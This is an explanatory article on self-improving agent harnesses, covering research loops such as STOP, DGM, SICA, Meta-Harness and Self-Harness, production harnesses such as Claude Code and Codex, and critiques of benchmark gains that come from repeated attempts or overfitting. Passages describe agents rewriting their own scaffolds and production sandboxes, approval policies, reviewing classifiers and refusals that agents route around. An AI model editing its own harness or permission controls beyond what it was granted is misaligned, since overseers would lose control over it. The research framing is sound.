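# Self-improving agent scaffolds in research: what results on minimal harnesses show about production systems

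## What a harness is and how research versions differ from production ones

A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent. It supplies the instructions, tools, memory and control code, and it determines when the work stops. Programmers use harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for everyday work. Researchers mostly study much smaller ones, some only about a hundred lines long.

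A harness is text and code, so an agent that can edit code can edit its own harness. In 2025 and 2026, research groups built systems that repeatedly run an agent on some tasks, read the results, and have the agent revise its harness, while the model's weights stay fixed. This is called harness evolution, and the groups often report large gains on benchmarks. Most of them start from a very small harness, and it is harder to determine how much of what they find also holds for the large harnesses that people use.

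### One task through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a single request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", through the loop that drives Claude Code. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call to run the test suite. A model can only produce text, so the harness executes the command. It appends the output, which shows three failures, to the conversation and calls the model again. The model's second reply contains tool calls to read the source file and its tests. Its third contains calls to edit the source and rerun the tests, and all three now pass. Its fourth reports the fix in one sentence and contains no tool call, which ends the loop.

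The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must send the whole conversation every time. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in OpenAI's product and points out that the total data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the history holds 100,000 tokens after a hundred steps, but the harness has sent about five million. Because each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, the provider can cache its earlier computation and reuse it, and the cost of running the model then grows roughly in a straight line. The reuse fails if the harness changes something early in the prompt, such as the list of tools, in the middle of a conversation, so a seemingly harmless edit to a harness can raise the cost without changing the score.

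Stopping rules also affect results. A developer can cap the number of tool-using round trips, and Anthropic notes that a cap of two would have ended the session above before the edit. The same model would then have failed the same task, so a benchmark score always reflects both the model and the harness.

### When a change counts as self-improvement

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding harnesses, describes an agent as "a model plus a harness." *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the agent at time *t* as a pair, *A*ₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the harness. The harness consists of prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing and safety constraints. Improving it means moving from Σₜ to Σₜ₊₁ while θ stays the same. Ren and colleagues treat the temporary state of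 the current task, such as half-finished plans and the conversation so far, as separate from both the model and the harness. That state strongly affects what the agent does next, but the agent normally discards it when the task ends.

Coding agents make the distinction easy to lose, because the agent's product is code and so is much of the agent. When the agent above repairs auth.ts, it improves a program. Had it also saved a note on how to run this project's tests, and had the harness loaded that note into the next session, the agent itself would have changed. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, set four conditions for calling this self-evolution:

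1. The change must affect an identifiable part of the agent. Polishing a patch does not count, however many rounds it takes.
2. The system must generate the change from its own coding experience. An engineer who reads the logs and rewrites the prompt is doing ordinary engineering.
3. The agent must keep the change and use it in later work. A note that nothing ever reads is just storage.
4. Later work must get better, in a comparison with the agent as it was before.

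The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires evidence that the agent has improved, not just a design that allows self-modification. A system that rewrites its harness a hundred times but solves no more tasks has not improved itself. Success on the task that prompted a change is not evidence for the change either, since an agent can write a correct patch and still draw a bad general rule from it.

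The two surveys disagree about the borderline case of agents that write a small tool partway through a task and use it for the rest of that task. Zhou and colleagues accept reuse within the same task, while Ren and colleagues require updates that outlast it. The stricter definition is more useful for studying what carries over, because it excludes tools that disappear when the task ends.

### What minimal harnesses contain

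*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), a study of harness evolution across programming languages and models, begins its edits from a nearly minimal seed harness. The system prompt has two sentences, to the effect that the agent can interact with a shell. A template adds the task and the submission procedure, which is to write the changes to a file and then print a completion marker. The only tool is bash, the standard Unix command line. The files for memory and for hooks (programs that a harness runs automatically at fixed moments, such as before a tool call) are empty.

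The seed deliberately offers no advice about running tests, building the project or keeping a change small. If such a rule appears in the evolved harness, it was therefore not inherited from the seed, which is useful to know. The omission is meant to show that the rule came from the agent's observed attempts, but the rule might equally have come from the model that does the editing, whose training data surely include plenty of advice about running tests.

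The same study uses mini-SWE-agent, from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the benchmark SWE-bench, as its example of careful human design. Its agent class is about a hundred lines of Python, with somewhat more for the connections to the model and the environment. It too has only bash. Each command runs as an independent process, and each step adds to a single list of messages. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, found that the first version of the code reads commands directly from the model's text, without a special tool-calling interface. The loop ends at a completion marker or at a limit on steps or cost, and errors go back into the message history for the model to handle.

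A harness can have minimal tools but an elaborate way of managing its memory. One example is Terminus 2, the reference agent of Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Its only tool is an interactive terminal session, in which it can send keystrokes, scroll and navigate menus. According to Harbor's *Terminus-2* page, it never asks the user anything. When fewer than 8,000 free tokens remain, one subagent (a helper agent with its own conversation) summarizes the history, a second asks what the summary left out, and a third answers from the full record. If the history still overflows, the harness tries a series of fallbacks.

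Researchers like these systems partly because they cost less to test. Every revision of a harness needs a fresh run over many tasks, and independent commands are easy to run in thousands of isolated containers. The runs are also easier to inspect. In mini-SWE-agent, the record of a run is identical to what the model saw, so any human or model reading the record sees the same evidence. A small harness also introduces few confounds. The maintainers of SWE-bench added a "Bash Only" leaderboard because entries on their main one differed in many ways at once, ranging from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. *HarnessCompass* (2026), which proposes a method of harness evolution, goes further and switches off the models' extended reasoning so that gains from reasoning cannot mask gains from the harness. This makes the experiment cleaner but less like the way people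 run these models.

If a minimal harness has no advice about testing, an edit that adds some may look like a discovery. Production harnesses already include much of what such edits would add.

### What production harnesses add

Claude Code and Codex run the loop described above, but they have more components around it than research harnesses do, many of them for situations that never arise in a benchmark.

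Some of the code in a harness limits how much tool output reaches the model and how long tools can run. A verbose build can print millions of characters. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes a command's output to a file and by default reads back at most 30,000 characters. If a successful result is long, the model receives a preview and a file path. Commands have a two-minute limit by default, which the model can raise to as much as ten minutes. A command that reaches its limit usually keeps running in the background while the model does something else. Codex also lets the model set a time limit on each shell command, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a default limit of 60 seconds for external tools that users connect.

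Harnesses must shrink the conversation history in long sessions, which both companies call compaction. Bolin explains that once a Codex conversation passes a threshold, the harness replaces it with a shorter list of items. Claude Code writes a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in the conversation can get lost this way, and advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a project file that the harness rereads from disk after compaction. Where a rule is stored in a production harness can therefore matter as much as its content, though a short benchmark run might never show the difference.

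Minimal systems have almost no permission controls of their own and rely on the container they run in. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex. A sandbox limits what commands can do. By default, they have no network access and can write only in the current workspace. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for permission. Users can send these requests to a reviewing agent, which checks for risks such as data theft and destructive actions. Claude Code has a similar arrangement, and in recent versions a classifier reviews most actions by default in interactive sessions. When the harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach.

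A research agent can rewrite its own harness because someone gave it write access, which a production agent may not have. In Codex, for example, the default sandbox makes the directory with the project's Codex configuration read-only, even inside the workspace.

Both products can also delegate work to subagents. A subagent in Claude Code works in a separate context window and returns only its final result to the main agent, so a long search through a code base does not fill up the main conversation. The user can interrupt at any point, queue a correction while a command runs, undo file edits or answer a multiple-choice question from the agent. Benchmarks have no user, so a benchmark run of Claude Code leaves these features unused. It may also leave out others, since Anthropic recommends a "bare mode" for scripted runs that skips hooks, memory, subagents and project instructions.

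Claude Code has a self-modifying component. It saves notes based on the user's corrections and preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of each session. This plausibly meets the first three of Zhou and colleagues' criteria, but whether it meets the fourth has to be measured.

Finally, production harnesses are fitted to particular models and change quickly, so a result about Claude Code, for example, describes one version running one model. Codex ships with separate instructions for different models. Claude Code always requires older models to read a file before editing it but relaxes the rule for newer ones, presumably because they seldom make the errors it once prevented. *Harness Engineering* compared snapshots of eight harnesses taken ninety days apart and found that developers had copied features from one another's harnesses, sometimes even the names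 of hooks, and had moved rules of behavior from prompts into configuration.

### Benchmarks and scores

SWE-bench gives an agent real issues to resolve from GitHub, the code-hosting site, and then runs tests on the repaired program. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 human-checked tasks. SWE-bench Pro uses longer changes from a wider range of code bases, and DeepSWE is another software engineering benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2025) covers tasks that an agent carries out at a command line inside a container. Its version number matters because version 2.0, released in November 2025, is harder and better verified than the original. Several studies of harness evolution use 2.1, and the current instructions for running the benchmark specify 4.0.0.

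The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt. pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely in pass@k. An agent that solves each task with probability 0.4 has a pass@1 of 40% and a pass@5 of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. An agent that solves half the tasks with probability 0.8 and never solves the other half also has a pass@1 of 40%, but its pass@5 is just under 50%. The second agent would need some new ability to score above 50%, however many attempts it gets. This difference matters when comparing an improved harness with simply trying again.

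A score also depends on which tasks produced it. Results on search tasks guide the edits, while held-out tasks are used only for the final measurement. *HarnessCompass* randomly selects 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified for evolution and keeps the other 450 unseen. It also reports a total over all 500, but that mixes the two sets, so the held-out score is the better one to use. The held-out score is also more precise than the score on the 50 search tasks. For an agent that solves 70% of tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points on 50 tasks and 2.2 on 450.

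### Five things "it transfers" can mean

When an evolved harness beats its seed on the search tasks, people who ask whether the gain transfers may mean any of five claims. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another.

1. The gain holds on new tasks from the same benchmark. Held-out tasks test this, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that no study should go without them. It is still a modest claim, because the new tasks share their format, their grading and often their code bases with the old ones.

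2. The gain holds on other benchmarks. A rule about how to hand in a patch is worth a good deal on SWE-bench and nothing on a task that asks for a running server.

3. The gain holds with other models. *HarnessCompass* tests this separately from new tasks, and rightly so. An edit that compensates for one model's habit may be useless to a model without the habit, like the read-before-edit rule in Claude Code.

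4. The gain survives in a mature harness. Here the change has to add something to what engineers have already built. An evolved rule for trimming long output could be a real improvement to a bare bash loop, hold up across tasks and models, and still do nothing in Claude Code, which trims output already. It could also do harm, if the two mechanisms interfere.

5. The gain appears in real use. Users interrupt, change their minds and withhold permissions, and they rarely supply hidden tests that settle whether the work is right. They also care about things that the tests in a benchmark do not check, such as whether a colleague can maintain the code afterwards. A higher pass@1 is some reason to expect better work under these conditions, but nobody has measured the better work by measuring pass@1.

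## How an agent rewrites its own harness

Most systems that improve a harness run the same loop, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes as sampling, evaluating and iterating. Without the details that differ between systems, it looks like this:

```
archive ← {seed harness, with its scores and traces}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent   ← choose a harness from the archive
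    evidence ← choose what to show the proposer
    child    ← proposer edits parent, given evidence
    if child fails a quick check: discard it, start again
    results  ← run solver with child on the search tasks, and grade
    if child passes the acceptance rule: add child and results to archive
return the best harness in the archive
```

The solver is the agent that attempts the tasks, and the proposer is the agent that edits the harness. A trace is the record of the model's messages, tool calls and tool results from a run.

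The loop works only under four conditions. Reruns must be cheap, and a program must grade the results because there are thousands of them, too many for people to read. The proposer needs write access to the harness. The model must stay frozen so that any improvement can be attributed to the harness. A benchmark in a container meets all four conditions. The developers of a production harness can edit its source code, but their users' tasks don't come with hidden tests for grading the results, and they change models often.

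### From proof to measurement

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* described a problem solver that can change any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Nobody can prove this about a change to an agent built on a language model. A new testing tool might help one model and hinder another, and the only way to find out is to try it. The systems below therefore test each change on a benchmark instead, which is practical, but the results can be misleading.

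Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built an early version. STOP edits an "improver", a short program *I* that takes another program *s*, a function *u* that scores it, and a language model *L*. The improver asks the model for better versions of *s* and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also a program, so it can take itself as input. All it needs is a score for improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces on *n* tasks:

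*û*(*I*) = (1/*n*) Σ *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

In each round the current improver works on its own code: *I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise, in which a program must work out which hidden subset of bits determines the label of a bit string, from examples that include some wrong labels. Average results on new instances rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were mostly reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong, and a damaged improver then has to edit itself in the next round. One of the better GPT-4 improvers also beat the seed on five other tasks. It raised the score on a type of logic puzzle from 21.2% to 75.1%, but on an assignment problem only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

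STOP depends heavily on fast grading. To score one improver, it must run that improver on every task, and each run scores many candidate programs. This is fine for puzzles that a computer can check in seconds, but would be impractical if every score took an hour of an agent's work.

A year later Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), used a "meta agent" running on GPT-4 to design agents that ran on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The framework had under a hundred lines of code, and the meta agent wrote just one function, which takes a task and returns an answer. It worked from an archive of earlier designs and their scores, which started with standard techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step. On ARC, a set of visual grid puzzles, the group ran the search on 20 questions and tested the resulting agents on 60 others. Several later systems were less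 careful about separating search questions from test questions. Hu and colleagues also report gains of 25.9% and 13.2% on two sets of math problems not used in the search. The search never changed the meta agent itself.

### One agent in both roles

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (SICA; Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) merges the agent that edits the harness with the agent that uses it. Editing a harness is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself, and the gains might compound.

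SICA's seed has more than a minimal harness, with file and shell tools, three subagents and an "overseer", a model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck. However, the seed can only edit a file by rewriting the whole file. In each round, the version with the highest utility so far reads the archive, chooses an improvement and implements it. Utility gives half the weight to the benchmark score and a quarter each to cost and speed. Over 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SICA's success rate on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

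Part of that gain came from finishing tasks within the five-minute limit, which Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge may have lowered the initial score. They attribute much of the early improvement to faster file editing and lower cost. A harness with a longer time limit would have had less to gain. The score also varied widely, at 44%, 27%, 53% and 51% in the last four rounds. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about seven points, and 53% is the highest of sixteen measurements, so it probably overstates the agent's performance somewhat.

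SICA improved little in a separate run on hard math and science questions. The reasoning model inside the harness, o3-mini, scores 87% and 79% on the two question sets by itself, while the whole agent averaged 76%. The researchers suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted reasoning the model already did well.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a simpler agent with two tools, bash and an editor that could only view or replace whole files. Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best agent could view a range of lines and replace a single string. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose among them. This is a different kind of gain, because the extra attempts cost money on every task.

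DGM's experiments also tested whether the gains compound. In one variant the seed agent did all the editing, like the fixed meta agent in ADAS, and the score reached 39.0%. So a fixed proposer accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained, and self-improvement for the other 11. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the fixed proposer accounted for 14 points and self-improvement for 10. Compounding seems to be real, but it contributes the smaller part of the gain. The evidence is thin, since one SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The group checked the stability of its results on Polyglot, which is far cheaper, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

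DGM also relies on a model outside the coding agent. OpenAI's o1 reads the logs and decides what to build, and the coding agent implements it. The rules for choosing and keeping agents are fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that make the modification procedure editable too.

Two systems from 2026 differ in what edits the harness. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has each model edit its own, without help from a stronger model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code, a production harness running Opus 4.6, to edit experimental harnesses for models as small as GPT-OSS-20B. Lee and colleagues think this only became practical around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. An outside editor is no help when the model using the harness is already the strongest available. A model that edits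 its own harness must be good enough to diagnose its own failures, and GPT-3.5 in STOP was not.

### Which version to edit next

SICA always builds on its best version. DGM gives every agent that can still edit code and has not yet reached a perfect score some chance of becoming a parent. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, the weight in the draw is

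*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves 20% of its tasks. Successful agents still get more children, but selection gradually shifts toward agents with few children.

A change can lower the score and still lead to a better agent later. In DGM's SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than the versions they were built from. A variant that always edited the best agent, as SICA does, reached 39.7%, while one that always edited the latest working agent reached only 23.0%, barely above the seed. An archive therefore seems worth keeping, if only to undo mistakes. The approach does require that failures be acceptable, since only about half of the agents that DGM generated could still edit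 code.

An agent's score may also be a poor predictor of how well its descendants perform. Wang and colleagues designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) to address this problem. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine rates an agent by the combined performance of its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. In practice, a search has to estimate this value from the descendants produced so far.

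*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier results on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates agents by their descendants, solved 56.7% after 512 hours of search, and DGM solved 53.3% after 1,231 hours. The scores differ by two tasks, so the time saved is the better argument for rating agents this way.

Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing which earlier harness to build on. The proposer can look at any of them and choose one, and it often starts from a strong one.

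### What the proposer reads

In DGM, o1 plans an edit using the agent's code, the log of a failed attempt at a task, the patch the agent wrote, and the benchmark's private tests and their results. The researchers inspected the edits and found no sign of answers copied from the tests. Even so, these inputs give the loop much more information than a pass or fail result, and most work outside a benchmark provides nothing comparable.

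Meta-Harness gives the proposer a folder for every earlier harness, containing its source code, scores and traces. The proposer searches these folders with ordinary command-line tools. A single evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens, far too many to fit in a prompt. In the run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round, about as many traces as source files.

The traces seem to matter most. Lee and colleagues tested this on text classification, where the harness selects which labeled examples to show the model. The median harness reached 34.6% on the search tasks when the proposer had only code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries of the runs, and 50.0% when it had the raw traces. The median harness produced with raw traces also beat the best one from either restricted version. Summaries presumably omit the details that explain a failure.

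In the Terminal-Bench run, the proposer had the full history of earlier edits and used it to change its approach when they failed. The search began with Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, a more refined harness that people had already tuned and that scored 64.4% in this run. The first two edits each combined a plausible bug fix with new instructions about cleaning up, and the score fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round the proposer attributed the drop to the instructions that the two edits shared, and tested bug fixes without them. The score recovered to 63.3%. Three more edits also scored below the starting point. In the seventh round the proposer left the existing parts alone and added a step before the first call to the model. The step runs one shell command to collect the contents of the working directory, the installed languages and the package managers, and puts them into the prompt.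 This took about 80 lines of code and produced the best harness of the run.

Self-Harness condenses the evidence it gives its proposer. It groups failures that match in what the grader rejected, how the agent's behavior contributed, and what general weakness lay behind it. The proposer sees the most common and most fixable patterns, along with behavior worth preserving and a list of earlier attempts. This seems similar to the summaries that did badly in Meta-Harness, but the two systems differ in too many ways for their results to show which approach is better. A weaker proposer might well struggle to find the relevant evidence in ten million tokens of logs.

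Self-Harness also lets the proposer change only declared parts of one configuration file, such as the instructions for starting a task, the verification advice and the rules for stopping a stuck agent. For MiniMax M2.5, the proposer switched on a rule that interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop repeating a failed approach. This setup assumes much less access than SICA or DGM does. The proposer's access is closer to that of a Claude Code user, who can change the instructions and hooks but not the program.

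### Which edits survive

DGM keeps any child that runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor. To save money, it tests in stages. On SWE-bench, every child gets 10 tasks, and those that pass this check get another 50. Only a child that solves more than 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets 140 more. Even so, 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, compared with about $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks.

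Self-Harness has a stricter rule. It divides the tasks into two groups and shows the proposer traces from only one of them. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the number of successes in each group, it accepts an edit only when

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0 and max(Δ₁, Δ₂) > 0.

An edit fails if it raises the number of solved tasks by ten in one group but lowers it by one in the other. If several edits pass in the same round, the system merges them and first tests the combination at the start of the next round.

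Zhang and colleagues call the second group "held-out", but its results decide which edits survive, so in the terms used here its tasks are search tasks. The rule also accepts some useless edits by chance. If an edit has no effect, each group still has slightly more than an even chance of not getting worse, so the edit passes more than a quarter of the time. Repeating the runs makes the measured change smaller but does not alter these odds much.

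This may explain an odd result on Terminal-Bench. With MiniMax M2.5, the score rose from 43.0% to 50.0% on the tasks whose traces the proposer saw, and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the others. Normally the tasks that prompted the edits would show the larger gain. But the scores on the other tasks represent 17 and 26 successes in 42 attempts, so a few chance successes can shift them by several points. With GLM-5 on SWE-bench Verified, the gain on tasks whose traces the proposer did not see was one success in 66 attempts.

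Still, both groups improved for all three models on all three benchmarks, and some gains are far too large to be due to chance. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks across several apps, GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0%.

### Writing tools in the middle of a task

Live-SWE-agent drops most of the loop. It adds instructions for writing tools to mini-SWE-agent, along with a message after every step prompting the agent to consider whether a new tool would help. A tool is a script that the agent saves and runs. In one case the agent wrote an editor that, unlike the standard command *sed*, warns when it cannot find the text to replace. In another it wrote a program to display library catalog records stored in a binary format, because the task involved a bug in reading them.

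Xia and colleagues compared the two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified with four models, using one attempt per task:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

Gains for all four models are fairly good evidence that the improvement is real, though with 500 tasks, a gain of three or four points for any one model could be chance. The method requires only permission to write and run scripts, with no search tasks, grader or reruns, so it is much easier to use outside a benchmark than the other systems.

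The tools disappear when the task ends, so the agent has not changed under the stricter definition of self-improvement from Ren and colleagues. Only the two prompts last, and people wrote those. The results are better evidence for a good manual edit to a minimal harness than for an agent that improves itself.

### Scores, costs and transfer tests

The table sets out the main experiments on coding and computer tasks. For Meta-Harness, the "before" scores are the leaderboard results of Terminus-KIRA.

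| | SICA | DGM | Meta-Harness | Self-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | File and shell tools, three subagents, overseer | Bash and a whole-file editor | Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA | Short prompt, file and shell tools |
| Solver | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (SWE-bench), o3-mini (Polyglot) | Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | MiniMax M2.5, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, GLM-5 |
| Proposer | Same agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o1 for diagnosis | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Same model as solver |
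| Search tasks | 50 from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench, two synthetic sets | Up to 200 from SWE-bench Verified; up to 50 from Polyglot | All 89 from Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 100 from SWE-bench Verified, 180 from AppWorld |
| Before and after | SWE-bench: 17% → 53% | SWE-bench: 20.0% → 50.0%; full Polyglot: 14.2% → 30.7% | Opus: 74.7% → 76.4%; Haiku: 33.7% → 37.6% | Terminal-Bench: 42.2% → 53.9%, 18.0% → 36.7%, 46.1% → 57.0% |
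| Cost of a run | About $7,000 | About $22,000 on SWE-bench | A few hours | Not in the main text |
| Transfer tests | None in the main text | Other models, benchmarks and languages | Other datasets and models, but not for coding | None in the main text beyond the second task group |

SICA and DGM achieved their scores with models from early 2025. By the end of that year, mini-SWE-agent, an unmodified hundred-line harness, solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified with the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet, well above what either system had reached.

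The Meta-Harness gain with Opus 4.6 is one or two tasks out of 89, and the search used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues defend searching on the test tasks by arguing that the benchmark is small and expensive, and that others also tune their harnesses to it. They also checked the code for answers to specific tasks. But Terminus-KIRA scored ten points lower in their search log than on the leaderboard. If test conditions can make that much difference, a 1.7-point lead over a leaderboard entry is weak evidence of a better harness.

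Their evidence outside coding is stronger. On nine new text classification datasets, the evolved harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best earlier design, which was made by hand. In mathematics, the group used GPT-OSS-20B as the solver to evolve a harness that retrieves solved problems as examples. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, this harness raised the scores of five models by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval, and four of those models had played no part in the search. A standard keyword search came within 1.3 points of the evolved harness, so most of the gain came from having any sensible retrieval.

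DGM has the widest set of transfer tests. Its gain carried over only partly to new tasks from the same benchmark. The Polyglot score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search and by 16.5 points on the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the remaining tasks was presumably slightly below 16.5 points.

Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than the reverse. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files in a large code base, while most Polyglot tasks require writing one file from scratch, so evolving on the harder tasks plausibly produced more general improvements. An agent that evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did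 about as well in the other languages as one that evolved on all the languages.

Results with other models depended on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, the evolved harness raised o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. With the seed harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than its predecessor, so the seed was probably limiting its performance. On Polyglot, where the harness had evolved with o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count these as improvements that generalize across models, but gains of about one point could easily be noise. Both Claude models scored higher with the seed than o3-mini did with the evolved harness, so the edits may mostly have fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models did not.

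## Better harness, repeated attempts or overfitting

A loop that tests ten versions of a harness on the same tasks also makes ten attempts at each task. It keeps the version with the best score, and its proposer has usually read what went wrong on those tasks. The score can therefore rise even if the harness is no better, either because more attempts bring more chances to succeed or because the edits fit these particular tasks. In 2026 several groups tried to separate these effects from real improvement, and they often found much less improvement than the headline scores suggest.

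### What five attempts do to a score

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any given attempt, and a checker always recognizes a correct answer. Allowing five independent attempts per task raises the expected score from 60% to 99% (1 − 0.4⁵) without any change to the agent.

Real agents gain less from repeated attempts, because an agent that has failed a task once is more likely to fail it again. If an agent always solves 45% of the tasks, never solves 25%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest on any attempt, it also scores 60% in a single attempt. Five attempts raise its score only to 45 + 30 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 74%.

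The number of tasks that an agent passes on some runs and fails on others depends on the agent and the benchmark. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test cases. The model passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. It would score 97% if a case counted as solved after one success in five runs.

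Trying many harnesses has the same effect. *HELIX* (2026) reports that a starting harness and 64 evolved ones together solved 79 of 100 tasks, while the starting harness alone solved 50. But the best single harness solved only 52, and 23 of the harnesses solved none. Sixty-five attempts with the starting harness would presumably also have solved more than 50 tasks, so the 29 additional tasks are not a measure of better design.

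### Four ways to spend five attempts

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Yike Wang and colleagues compared harness evolution with simple repetition on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They gave each of four methods five attempts per task, starting from the same minimal harness with only a bash tool:

- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the same harness.
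- Sequential refinement also keeps the harness, but each new attempt starts from a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution attempts every task once, edits the harness that all tasks share, and repeats.
- Harness scaling edits a separate harness for each task between attempts.

For harness evolution the group used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a published method that edits prompts, tools, memory and the code that runs between an agent's steps. In half of the experiments the methods never saw the benchmark's tests, and the model had to judge its own work. In the other half they saw the test results and could use them to pick a successful attempt. These are the averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini:

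| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

When tests are available, pass@5 gives a fairer comparison of harness evolution and parallel sampling than pass@1. Five attempts with harness edits in between solved 79.0% of the tasks, and five attempts without edits solved 82.0%, so the edits added nothing beyond what repetition would have achieved. The pass@1 scores, 69.7% for the evolved harness and 82.0% for parallel sampling, are less comparable because the evolved harness gets one attempt, while parallel sampling is scored after the tests have picked the best of five. This selection is also why parallel sampling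 has identical pass@1 and pass@5 scores.

In a single attempt, the evolved harness beat the seed harness by 2.1 points, which is within the noise. The group measured GPT-5.4 mini with the seed harness twice, once for each half of the study, and the two scores, 59.4% and 56.9%, differed by 2.5 points.

The gain from repeated attempts also depends heavily on how the answer is chosen. Parallel sampling raised scores by 14.4 points when tests chose the answer and by 4.1 when the model did. Even with tests, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 69.9% to 84.8%, while independent attempts would have taken it to 99.8%, so its attempts were far from independent. Harness evolution without tests lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

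Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten attempts for Claude Opus 4.6. With tests, parallel sampling solved 88.7% of the tasks at least once, and harness evolution solved 86.5%. Harness scaling did best at 94.4%, followed by sequential refinement at 93.1%. The group considers the difference between these top two to be within the variation between runs.

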